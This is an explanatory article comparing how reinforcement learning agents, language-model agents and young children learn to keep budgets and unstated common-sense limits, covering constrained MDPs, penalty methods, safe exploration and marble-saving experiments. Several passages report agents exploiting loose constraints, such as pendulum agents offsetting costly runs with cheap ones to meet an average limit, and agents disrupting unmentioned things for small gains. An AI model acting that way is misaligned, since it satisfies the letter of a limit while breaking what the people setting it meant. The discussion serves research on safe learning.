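# How reinforcement learning agents and people learn common-sense limits such as budgets

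## What a budget is, and how a learning agent differs from a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that scored well. Many of its tasks come with constraints, which are limits on behaviour that hold whatever the goal is. A budget is a constraint on a running total over a period, such as money spent in a week, moves made in a game, or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) used in a conversation. *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2018), for instance, uses reinforcement learning to bid for advertising space within a budget. People mostly learn to keep budgets in other ways, and this difference affects how much experience an artificial agent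 needs and how much damage it does while getting it.

Suppose a student receives ten dollars on Monday and hears that the money has to last until Sunday. She can divide ten by seven before she buys anything. If she spends half of it on Monday's lunch, she can foresee having little left for the weekend, even if she has never run short before.

Now suppose the same ten dollars go to a from-scratch agent, which starts with random behaviour and learns only from its own rewards and costs. On each day of a simulated week it can buy nothing, a two-dollar snack or a five-dollar lunch, and it scores points for what it eats. There are 2,187 possible sequences of choices over the seven days, and at first the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If it chooses at random, it will run short before Sunday in most weeks. Running short means days without points, but Monday's lunch, which helped cause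 the shortage, scored well at the time. The link between early spending and later shortages becomes clear in the scores only over many such weeks.

A computer can simulate thousands of weeks very quickly, so learning this way is acceptable in this toy case. When the money is real, two standards matter. Sample efficiency is how little experience (actions, lives, episodes) a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Safe exploration is learning about an unknown environment without making unacceptable mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates safe exploration with a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

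### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

*Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a study of heating and cooling in buildings, defines most of the basic terms in the usual way. The state is a snapshot of the environment that influences the agent's decision, and the action is that decision. The reward is a number that measures how good the action was in that state. An episode is a complete run from an initial state to a terminal one, such as the simulated week above. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning changes this rule.

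What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a meal missed the following Sunday counts about half as much in Monday's calculation as one missed on Monday, since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53. Discounting is mathematically useful, but it gives less weight to delayed harm, which is the kind overspending causes.

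Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counts delayed consequences among the field's central difficulties. The standard tool for handling them is the value of a state, which is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the Bellman equation defines each state's value in terms of the rewards of the states that follow it. In the simplest methods, a bad outcome therefore lowers the values of earlier states one step at a time. Going hungry on Sunday first lowers the value of having no money on Saturday. In a later episode, that lowers the value of having almost no money on Friday, and the effect takes several more episodes to reach Monday's lunch.

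The agent must also explore, because if it always took the action with the best score so far, it might never discover a better one. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several remedies: occasionally picking a different action, favouring promising actions without excluding the rest, or adding a bonus for actions that the agent has seldom tried in a given state. Exploration makes it harder to keep to a budget, because at the start the agent has seldom tried spending everything on Monday and may therefore try it.

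### A physical limit, a stated limit and an unstated one

The word "budget" covers three situations that call for different kinds of learning.

In the simplest kind of budget, spending stops when the money runs out. *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem* (2019) describes a program that buys pieces of information about a case before classifying it. The designers remove every purchase that would exceed the budget from the list of available actions, so that "the environment itself enforces the constraint". The agent cannot overspend, so it only has to learn to spend well. An agent trained from scratch can learn this from reward alone, because it loses points when its money runs out.

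A stated limit is different because the learner can break it. An employee with a company card and a travel allowance of 200 dollars a day can usually still pay a bill of 250. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses this kind of limit. A language-model agent reads its initial and remaining budget as part of its text, and after each turn the system subtracts the cost of what the agent did. Because the agent can still exceed the limit, the training rewards depend on spending as a fraction of the budget, and anything above 1 counts as overspending. From here on, "cost" means the amount an action adds to the running total, and "violation" means the total passing its limit.

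An agent trained from scratch cannot read the rule, so somebody has to convert it into a signal, most obviously a penalty. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that larger rewards later can compensate for a penalty. If overspending loses the agent five points and the extra purchase earns it eight, the agent gains three points every week it overspends, so the penalty doesn't enforce the limit. Blocking the action avoids this, but then a human has to work out beforehand which actions lead to unacceptable outcomes.

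Common-sense limits are the ones people leave unstated. Somebody who gives a friend a bank card to buy milk does not add that the friend should leave the rest of the account alone. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They write that the designer should have asked for something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, likewise assumes that any goal normally comes with such "implicit safety constraints". "Common sense" seems the right phrase because almost everyone already holds these limits, which is why speakers leave them out. The limits also carry over from task to task, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the job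 is cleaning or painting.

A reward for the task alone gives the agent no information about such a limit. Suppose the agent earns one point when the milk is in the kitchen. If it spends three dollars in one episode and three hundred on a courier in another, both episodes return one point. More experience doesn't help, because the returns are still equal after a million attempts. If the courier is a minute faster and the designer has discounted later rewards, training will favour the courier. Amodei and colleagues describe this as implicit indifference, where an objective that covers only one aspect of the environment gives the agent reason to disrupt the others for even a tiny advantage.

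A designer can get an agent to limit its spending by penalizing it for the money it spends. Money is a comparatively easy case because it already comes as a number. But a sensible person would protect many other things too, and it may not be feasible to list them all and set a penalty for each. Researchers have therefore looked for other sources of this information. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds a reward for remaining able to carry out future tasks, which an agent could not do after emptying the account, but somebody still has to choose which future tasks count. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) uses evidence that people leave behind. When a simulated person called Alice has walked around a vase, the algorithm infers from the unbroken vase that breaking it is bad. A savings account built up over ten years is similar evidence, although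 the published tests are toy rooms with vases, trains and apples.

### Why a budget is harder to learn than "do not touch"

A budget limits the total of many actions, whereas a rule such as "Do not touch the stove" forbids a single action. Someone with ten dollars can buy two five-dollar lunches but not a third, even though the third is identical to the first two. The harm from overspending also comes late, after a series of purchases that each looked good, while a child who touches a hot stove feels the harm within a second.

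The deepest difference is that the right choice depends on what is left. If b is the remaining budget and c the cost of the latest action, then after each step

b(next) = b − c

and a violation occurs when b falls below zero. A small example in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) shows what follows for the agent. Its first action has a random cost, and whatever that cost turns out to be, the agent then arrives at the same next state. Which action is right there depends on how much of the budget the first one used up. A policy that maps states to actions cannot express this, because the state looks identical in both cases. The policy has to take the remaining budget as a second input.

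*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that an agent can track its total spending instead of its whole history of purchases, and that a policy without this total must either be overly cautious or risk going over budget. But tracking the total means the agent needs more experience to learn. In the ten-dollar week, it has to learn about as many as 77 combinations of day and whole dollars remaining, instead of just seven days. If it stores a separate score for each combination, it learns nothing about a Wednesday with three dollars left from a Wednesday with eight.

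The length of the period a budget covers also matters. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020), a paper on planning repairs to ageing structures, describes two extremes, a cap on every decision step and a single cap on all spending over the system's entire life. A cap on each step is much like an ordinary prohibition, because the action that breaks it does so immediately. Parents simplify a budget in the same way when they pay an allowance by the day rather than by the week. Over a longer period, someone has to divide up the sum. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy does this by choosing the budget for the next step along with each action. Much of this work builds on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard formal model, in which an agent earns as much reward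 as it can while keeping its expected cost under a limit.

### People, from-scratch agents and language-model agents

Prior knowledge is what a learner knows before its first action in a task, whether innate, learned earlier or taught. An agent trained from scratch has almost none. It starts without language, arithmetic or the idea that spent money is gone. But "from scratch" is a matter of degree, because designers decide what the state contains, which actions exist and what earns reward. They do much of the agent's work for it if they include the bank balance in the state.

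People bring many abilities to a new task that help them learn it. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, draw on developmental psychology to list what makes children fast learners. Children apply what they learned in one task to the next, so they master new tasks in a few trials. They also acquire language rapidly and work out what a teacher means. Working out what a teacher means draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict and learn. A child with a theory of mind can guess that borrowing another ten dollars from a sister is not what her parent meant by "make it last".

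People also have a world model, an internal account of how their environment works, which they can use to predict the results of their actions. Simulations in *Learning the optimal buffer-stock consumption rule of Carroll* (Yıldızoğlu, Sénégas and colleagues, 2014) suggest that such a model matters for managing money. Simulated consumers had to learn how much to spend and how much to hold in reserve. Those who only adapted to experience or imitated others did not learn to spend satisfactorily, but those who formed expectations from an evolving mental model improved.

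*Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (Brown, 2008) tested how real people learn to spend and save. Seventy-two students in California and Singapore played seven simulated lifetimes of 30 periods each, deciding how much to spend from a random income in each period. Half learned only from their own play. In their first lifetime they spent too much until about period 20, but by the fourth their spending no longer differed significantly from the best plan for the money they had left. The other half first saw the records of three earlier players (the highest earner, the lowest earner and one picked at random) and came close to the best plan almost immediately. Brown contrasts these results with earlier simulations, in which consumers learning by simple reinforcement took unreasonably long to learn to save.

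The students in this comparison had some advantages over most people. They were unusually good at analytical thinking, they had passed a quiz on the rules, and a spreadsheet showed them what each amount of spending would earn. Results were less impressive in *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings* (Duffy and Orland, 2025), where students played 30 lifetimes of only three periods and their departures from the predicted savings shrank by just 13 to 25 percent. Help from others does seem to improve results reliably. *Precautionary saving and social learning across generations* (Ballinger, Palumbo and Wilcox, 2003) put players into three-member "families" and found that those who could watch or talk to a predecessor did significantly better. But all these experiments tested how well people spend, which is harder than staying within a sum. Brown's students could not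 borrow at all, so they had no way to exceed their limit. People probably grasp at once only the simpler point that money spent on Monday is gone by Sunday.

People sometimes overspend even when they understand a budget and have all the information they need, whereas an agent learning from scratch overspends at first because it lacks information. In a second experiment, Brown rewarded thirsty students with sips of soft drink. Those who received each sip immediately overspent early and ended up with 179 millilitres on average, compared with 226 for those whose sips came ten minutes later.

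Language-model agents fall somewhere between the two. Developers build them on a model trained first on large amounts of text and then, usually, by reinforcement learning. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes the usual sequence: training on text supplies broad knowledge of language and the world, fine-tuning on instructions extends it to new tasks, and feedback from people adjusts behaviour towards what they prefer. Such an agent can therefore read "ten dollars, until Sunday" before it acts, and its training text very likely included plenty of advice about money, but it has never spent an allowance. Chua and colleagues argue that the usual training often fails to guarantee that a model respects constraints in situations unlike those it trained on, so an agent may overspend a budget even when it can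 state the limit correctly.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can establish how many mistakes a learner without prior knowledge must make in the worst case, whatever algorithm it uses, but not how often real tasks resemble that case. Experiments with children and adults show what people do at a given age and with given instructions, but they rarely isolate one cause because experimenters cannot remove what participants already know. Games that both people and agents play allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can count moves and lives the same way for both.

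Attempts to give an agent a limit in advance, through words, examples or correction, work more like an intervention. If adding one piece of information removes most of the violations, the lack of that information was probably a large part of the problem. Tests that give language-model agents a budget to keep start with agents that already have language and a great deal of second-hand knowledge, so when these agents overspend, the cause must be something other than ignorance of what a budget is.

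## What trial and error must cost a learner with no prior knowledge

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) extends an ordinary Markov decision process, which lists the states an environment can be in, the actions available in each state, the reward for each action, and the probability that the action leads to each possible next state. The CMDP adds a cost for each action and a limit d on the total cost. Write J_R for the total reward a policy earns in an episode, averaged over everything that chance might do, and J_C for the total cost averaged in the same way. The problem is then to

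maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

A computer that has all these numbers can calculate the best plan under fixed limits before the agent takes any action, so it needs no trial and error. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2022) notes that the traditional method for this is linear programming. An agent trained from scratch does not have the numbers, so it has to estimate them by acting, and some of those actions will break the limit.

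### A penalty that rises after the limit has been broken

Because a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty, the Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It folds the reward and the limit into one score, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, gives in its usual form:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is the number of points the agent loses for each unit of average cost above the limit. Bista describes it as a learned price of violation.

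Training repeats a short cycle. First the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program averages the rewards and costs. Next the program changes the policy slightly, in whatever direction raises L. Then it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a small number that sets how fast λ changes. The "max" keeps λ from falling below zero, because a negative λ would reward the agent for running up costs.

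*CRAX* (2026), a collection of test tasks for this kind of training, calls a policy safe if its cost is below 25, so this example uses d = 25. Training begins with λ = 0 and η = 0.1, and the first batch of episodes has an average cost of 60. This raises λ to 0 + 0.1 × (60 − 25) = 3.5. If the next batch averages 40, λ rises to 5. If the one after that averages 20, λ falls to 4.5.

When λ starts at zero, the penalty stays at zero until a batch has gone over the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "violation-triggered" and notes that it happens even with exact cost estimates. The delay also causes trouble later in training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that λ and the cost tend to oscillate, so agents keep breaking the limit as they train. Their fix borrows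 from the controllers used in thermostats and cruise control. It adjusts λ according to the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is rising, as well as the excess built up over past batches.

Starting with a high penalty λ would not change the first batch, because an untrained policy produces that batch and λ only affects how the program then changes the policy. The designer would also have to guess the right value. If λ is too low, it deters nothing, and if it is too high, the agent may learn to do nothing at all. The right value depends on how much reward the agent can gain per unit of cost in that environment, which is part of what it is being trained to learn.

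*CRAX* judges whether the final policy is "safe" by its average cost over 128 test episodes, so an agent can qualify after any number of violations in training. That standard seems fair if the agent trains in a simulator, but poor if it trains on a real bank account.

### An average limit is weaker than a weekly one

J_C is an average, which makes it a weak form of budget. Suppose a household has 10 dollars a week for treats. A policy that spends nothing in half the weeks and 20 dollars in the other half averages 10 dollars a week, so it satisfies the CMDP's constraint even though it breaks the weekly limit half the time.

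Whether that is a problem depends partly on the order of the weeks. If unspent money carries over, spending nothing one week and 20 dollars the next is just saving. Spending the 20 dollars first requires a loan. The average is 10 dollars a week in both cases, so a limit on the average does not distinguish saving from borrowing.

Real training methods produce agents that exploit this slack. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trained simulated agents to balance a double pendulum, a rod with a joint in the middle, while keeping a running safety cost under a budget. Under two widely used methods, agents learned to pursue performance from some starting positions and keep costs down from others, so the low costs offset the high ones. The average cost was within the limit, but costs varied widely between runs, and the worst runs looked like those of an agent with no limit.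 The pendulum's movement involved no randomness, so bad luck did not cause this variation.

A designer can set a stricter limit than one on the average cost of all runs, such as a limit on the average cost of the worst one percent. Sootla and colleagues tried a version of this, and a significant number of runs still went over. The strictest option requires every run to stay within the limit, apart from events of probability zero. A parent who says "make it last until Sunday" usually means this kind of limit. An airline needs it too, because a landing procedure that works 99 times in 100 would be disastrous.

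Average reward can also be misleading. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps, but there is a one percent chance that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 trips, and a destroyed robot earns nothing more.

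A second example is about money. A player starts with 100 and can stake all of it on a coin that adds 50 percent on heads and takes 40 percent on tails, for an average gain of 5 percent a round. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. They average about 110, but three of the four are losses. In a longer simulation of ten players who staked everything each time, all ten ended close to zero. An agent trained by a standard method bet less wildly but still finished with less than it started with. The average stays high because a few players win enormous fortunes, while most lose money. A person living on a budget gets only one sequence of weeks, so an average over thousands of imaginary households is a poor guide to how that person will fare.

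### Letting the agent see its balance

The right choice depends on how much of the budget is left, so Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state. They do this in the environment and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. They also change the reward, so that the agent receives its usual reward while the remaining budget is zero or more, but a large fixed penalty at every step once it falls below zero.

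In the mathematical version, the penalty for overspending is infinite. Even a small chance of overspending makes a policy's average score infinitely bad, because an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. A policy with a finite average score must therefore stay within the budget in every run, again leaving aside events of probability zero. The penalty turns the constrained problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a slightly larger state, which existing algorithms can work on directly.

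A computer can't train on infinite numbers, so the working version uses a large finite penalty. In the pendulum task, the ordinary score changed by at most one point per step, and the penalty was 200. Raising the penalty from zero to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget. With a penalty of 10,000 or more, some runs went over budget again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training.

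They also tested what happens without each part. When they removed the penalty and left the balance visible, the agent behaved much like one with no limit, because it lost nothing by overdrawing. When they kept the penalty and hid the balance, the agent underspent, and its performance on the task suffered. It seemed to be "hedging its bets" by leaving part of the budget unused, which is sensible when it can't check how much is left.

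The one exception was a simpler pendulum task, where hiding the balance did little harm. Every test began from nearly the same position and unfolded in much the same way, so the amount spent by a given moment was nearly the same each time. Similarly, a person whose weeks are all identical could stay within a budget by habit, without counting. An agent that cannot see its balance can follow a fixed plan or hold back a margin, but it cannot do most of what budgeting involves, which is adjusting when one week costs more than another.

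A visible balance also lets the budget change. One set of agents, trained with starting budgets picked at random between 5 and 100, stayed within limits of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only at 60. A person told to manage on eight dollars instead of ten doesn't need to learn again from scratch either, although the agents had practised on a range that included both test budgets.

Sootla and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the extra experience an agent needs to track a balance, for cases where the designer knows in advance how much each action will take from the balance. The agent then doesn't have to learn how the balance changes. In the ten-dollar week, a program with the price list can calculate what a two-dollar snack would have left from any starting sum, so it can apply one Wednesday's experience to every possible Wednesday balance. People can do this because they already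 know how to subtract.

None of this protects the agent while it learns. The agent learns nothing from the penalty until after incurring it, and Sootla and colleagues say their method doesn't solve the problem of violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reported that changing the starting budget during training can reduce these violations. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-grid tasks, still includes the method as a standard comparison alongside the Lagrangian ones.

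### Ten tokens and a toy

Even an agent that can see its balance has to come across a good plan before it can learn from it. A small invented example shows roughly how long that can take.

A learner receives ten tokens. A treat worth one point is on sale every day for two tokens, and a toy worth 100 points is on sale on the last day for six. The learner can afford the toy only if it has bought at most two treats before the last day. The best plan is to buy two treats and then the toy, which earns 102 points, while spending everything on treats earns five. The learner knows none of this at the start, so it tosses a coin each day to decide whether to buy.

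Suppose six days come before the toy, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely sequences of coin tosses. One sequence contains no purchases, six contain one and fifteen contain two, so 22 of the 64 leave enough money for the toy. The learner can afford the toy in about 34 percent of tries.

Now suppose 29 days come before the last day. Of the 2²⁹ (about 537 million) possible sequences, 436 (1 + 29 + 406) have at most two purchases, so the learner reaches the last day with enough tokens about once in 1.2 million episodes. If an episode took a real month, this would take about 100,000 years on average. A simulator that ran a thousand episodes a second would need about 20 minutes, which explains why people who train agents in simulation can often be relaxed about this problem.

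Learning from reward makes the search harder at first. Treats give an immediate reward, so an agent that has never had the toy will learn to buy more treats. If its chance of buying one rises to 90 percent a day, it saves enough tokens for the toy only about once in 790 episodes, even in the six-day version.

These figures are for a learner that decides by coin toss, and they aren't a minimum for all learners. With 30 days and six possible balances, there are at most 180 combinations of day and balance. An agent that recorded which combinations it had reached, and steered toward those it had seldom seen, would reach the last day with six tokens far sooner. It could do this only if the designer had included the balance in its state. Initial habits also matter a great deal. A learner that starts out buying on one day in ten, instead of one in two, keeps enough for the toy in 43 percent of the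 29-day episodes, so even a slight hint that purchases should be rare removes most of the difficulty.

A learner who understands the sentence "Keep six tokens for the last day" buys a treat only when holding at least eight tokens, and gets the toy on the first try. In a couple of seconds, the sentence conveys about as much information as twenty yes-or-no answers, which is enough to pick out one case in 1.2 million. An agent trained from scratch cannot read, so the sentence doesn't help it.

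### Mistakes with no second try

The token game restarts with ten new tokens after each failure. In other settings, some mistakes end the game permanently, and the theoretical results are then much worse for the learner.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives about the smallest possible example. An agent has two actions. In one world, the first action earns a point every time, and the second leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state with no reward from then on. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it acts, and by then it may already be in the trap. If it chooses the first action with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. In at least one of them, the probability is therefore a half or more, however good the agent's algorithm or fast its computer.

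Researchers usually avoid the difficulty in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps, so the agent can always get back to where it was. Others divide the agent's life into episodes and reset everything between them, which means accepting many fatal mistakes during training. A weekly allowance works much like these resets, because new money arrives each week however the last was spent, but someone who loses their life savings gets no reset. Kosoy adds that standard algorithms explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they come across.

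Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove more broadly that it is very dangerous for an agent to be "asymptotically optimal". In any environment that a computer program could in principle generate, such an agent's prospects eventually approach the best available from its current position. This is a modest requirement. Even an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it, because nothing better is available from inside the trap.

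The proof compares two environments. Suppose that in the first, the agent tries some course of action a few times and then never again. The second environment matches the first, except that one more try would bring the highest possible reward forever. Because the agent never makes that try, it observes the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it keeps missing that reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment must therefore keep trying everything for as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.

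If a course of action has at least a one percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a one percent chance of surviving 500 tries, and that chance shrinks towards zero as it keeps trying. The agent can avoid this only if it loses the opportunity to take that course. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because anything with no means left of harming itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too. Their theorem assumes that the agent cannot get near-perfect rewards for ever in the real environment, though they say the result holds without that assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

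The theorem covers unlimited time and sets no date for an agent's destruction, so an agent could work for a thousand years first. It also applies only to agents that never rule out any computable environment, however implausible. People rule out many, as one of the three researchers did when he wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He recalls thinking it unlikely and never trying, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. Most agents in use aren't guaranteed to be optimal in every possible environment, so the theorem doesn't predict their destruction or show that they are safe.

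An agent can also stop exploring when the odds look poor. Cohen and colleagues work through a case in which one action always yields half a point. A second action yields nothing until some unknown moment and a full point from then on, with an even chance that the moment never comes. An agent that weighs these possibilities by their probabilities should try the second action at the start, because there is a one-in-four chance that it yields a point immediately. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, further tries are no longer worth giving up the half point. It then stops trying, though the second action might have started yielding points at step 101. Safety of this kind depends on the probabilities the agent begins with, which are a form of prior knowledge.

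### What a safe learner has to be given first

Algorithms with a safety guarantee all start with some knowledge, but they differ in the form of that knowledge and in who supplies it.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) begins with a person learning to fly a model helicopter. A novice lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely if the engine is switched off. Building on this example, the paper defines an exploration policy as safe if the agent, stopped at any moment, could return to its starting point with at least some chosen probability. The agent needs a prior belief about how the environment works to calculate that probability. The belief also has to connect one place with another, so that the agent can learn something about a cliff from the slope leading up to it.

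Two counterexamples show why a list of forbidden places is not enough to keep an agent safe. In one, the same action in the same state can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because safety depends on how often the agent takes that action, as with purchases on a budget. In the other, the agent knows that one of two paths leads home but not which one, and this knowledge doesn't help if the wrong path is fatal.

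Deciding whether any safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that a computer can check. Their agent stays safe but may reject some harmless exploration. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an agent that starts from places already known to be safe and works outwards to new ones.

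The E4 algorithm of Bossens and Bishop keeps an agent's expected cost within a budget throughout learning, with high probability. The agent divides states into known ones, where it has tried every action often enough to predict the results, and unknown ones. In unknown states, it tries the actions it has used least, and it returns to known states while the remaining budget still covers the cost of getting back. It assumes that every step in an unknown state has the maximum cost until it learns otherwise.

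In one worked example, the total budget is 25 and no step can cost more than 1. The agent can spend about 17.5 on a trip into unknown territory, which covers 21 steps at the maximum cost because later costs are slightly discounted. The return takes at most three steps on average, so the agent reserves three steps for it first, as many cautious people might, and has 18 left for exploring. It then takes 196 steps in familiar territory before exploring again.

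The guarantee depends on several things that the agent did not learn for itself. Somebody has to specify the most money or harm that a single step can involve, which is easy for money and harder for injuries. Every state must be reachable from every other within a limited number of steps, which assumes there are no traps. The agent also needs a policy that is safe in familiar states, and a set of possible rules for the unknown states that very probably includes the true ones. Before the agent has visited the unknown states, that set has to come largely from an expert. In Bossens and Bishop's example, the expert knows that the area has walls and that opposite walls are at least five steps apart.

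E4 also limits an average, so Bossens and Bishop suggest that users who care about single runs aim for a budget three standard deviations below the real one. If costs follow a bell curve, about one run in a thousand will then exceed the real budget. If nothing is known about their distribution, the guarantee is only that no more than one in ten will. The proof also requires many visits to a state before it counts as known, and that number grows with the fourth power of the number of states. Tracking the balance in the ten-dollar week turns 7 states into 77, which on this bound alone would multiply the required visits to each state by 11⁴, or 14,641. Bounds of this type cover the worst case at every step, and an agent may need far fewer visits in practice.

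Kosoy's agent gets the knowledge it lacks from an adviser. At each step the agent can choose an action itself or let the adviser choose. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action, but it can otherwise be mediocre. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It acts alone only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out, and otherwise it asks. It needs help less and less often. When the agent plans sixteen times as far ahead, the bound on its requests for help only roughly doubles.

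Cohen and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for a wider range of environments, with an agent that defers to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers. It gives up the guarantee of reaching the optimum, which was the source of the danger. They also warn that a mentor may avoid a dangerous action only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and so might not recognise the danger if asked to approve it. For example, a parent who has never been tempted by online casinos may not think to mention them.

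These guarantees hold only when their assumptions do. If the expert's list of possible rules omits the true one, or the adviser sometimes walks into traps, the proof no longer applies and doesn't estimate how bad the results will be. The proofs for Kosoy's method and for E4 also cover only finite numbers of states and actions, while an agent built on a large neural network may never encounter exactly the same situation twice.

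Applied to people, the proofs show only that a learner who reliably avoids fatal mistakes, across environments where different actions are fatal, must have got some information from a source other than their own fatal mistakes. They don't show where a child gets it. A seven-year-old who makes an allowance last the first time might be drawing on an inborn reluctance to run out of things, a parent's advice, or the experience of having once eaten all the sweets on the first day of a holiday.

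## How children come to save and budget

Experiments can partly separate what children learn about saving from other people and what they learn by running out. An experimenter can advise one group of preschoolers, give another group only a second try, and compare how much each group saves.

### Three marbles and two games

Most of these experiments adapt a task that the psychologists Jennifer Metcalf and Cristina Atance introduced in 2011. An experimenter shows a child two rooms, each with nothing to play with except a marble game. The game in the first room has one run for a marble to roll down. The game in the second has three, and most children like it better. The experimenter drops a marble into each game to show that it ends up in a closed box and stays there. She then gives the child three marbles, explains that there are no others, and says the child will spend three minutes in the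 first room and then three in the second. In both rooms she puts on headphones and pretends to work, so a child with no marbles left has nothing to do.

Metcalf and Atance tested whether 74 children aged three to five would save marbles for a better game. Of those who visited the small game first, 39 percent kept at least one marble, and the five-year-olds did not save significantly more than the three-year-olds. *Imagining the future improves saving in preschoolers* (Zhang, Vohs and Carlson, 2024) cites a later study by Lee and Carlson in which 26 percent of three-year-olds saved a marble.

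The children saved more when the better game came later. Those children saved 1.13 marbles on average over two rounds, compared with 0.72 for those who visited the better game first.

Like Brown's students, these children could not exceed their limit, so the task tested only whether they would spread a fixed supply over time. It did not test whether they would leave some sweets for tomorrow if a parent asked them to.

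A learner that decided by coin toss, like the one with the ten tokens, would usually do much worse than these children. If it tossed a coin every ten seconds to decide whether to drop a marble, it would make 18 decisions in the first room and have a marble left at the end about once in 1,500 tries. The ten-second interval is an assumption, and a different one would change the figure. But whatever the interval, the children had the advantage of knowing before their first move that a better game was coming and that they would not get used marbles back, which makes 39 percent a poor result.

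### What one failure teaches

After the second three minutes, the experimenter said she had found three more marbles, and the child went through both rooms again. This time 72 percent of the children who started with the small game saved at least one marble, up from 39 percent. Among those who started with the better game, the share rose from 29 to 63 percent. These children had nothing better to save for, so they were probably trying to avoid another three minutes of boredom.

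In both groups, a single round raised the share of children who saved by about 33 percentage points. Many of the children seem to have connected the empty bag with their earlier choices immediately, because they already understood that using the marbles had emptied it. The simplest reinforcement learning methods would need several rounds to make that connection.

By the second round, though, the small game was no longer new, and some children may have followed the instructions better. Researchers would need another group of children who got to know both games without ever running out to tell these explanations apart. On the other hand, the children saved more even though they had just seen three marbles appear after an adult said there were no more, which gave them a reason to save less.

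Children are more willing to wait for a reward when they trust the adult who promised it, because saving is worthwhile only if the later reward arrives. After an adult promises better art supplies and comes back without them, children give up sooner when that adult asks them to wait for a second marshmallow. This is a reasonable response to a broken promise, though it looks like poor self-control.

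*Preschoolers' Saving Behavior* (Kamawar, Connolly and colleagues, 2018) allows a rough comparison between experience and planning. In the study, 54 children aged about three and a half to six played two rounds of the marble task. Before playing, 29 had a chance to make a budget by dividing their marbles between two bowls, while the other 25 got only the usual instructions. In the first round, the children who budgeted saved significantly more. In the second, the others improved and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Planning therefore seems to have helped about as much as one round of experience, although a study with fewer than 30 children in each group could easily miss a modest difference.

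### Help before the first try

Metcalf and Atance suspected that many children spent everything because saving had not occurred to them. In 2017, Atance and colleagues tested this idea by giving children five marbles to use in two rooms. Before some of the children entered the first room, the experimenter told them they could use all their marbles there or save some for the other room, without recommending either choice. Zhang and colleagues report that children who heard this saved 1.6 marbles on average, compared with 0.67 for those who did not.

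Older children also saved more in this experiment. The averages were 0.69 marbles at age three, 1.07 at four and 1.68 at five (Dueck, 2021, *Children's Saving*). The sentence seems to have helped children of all three ages about equally.

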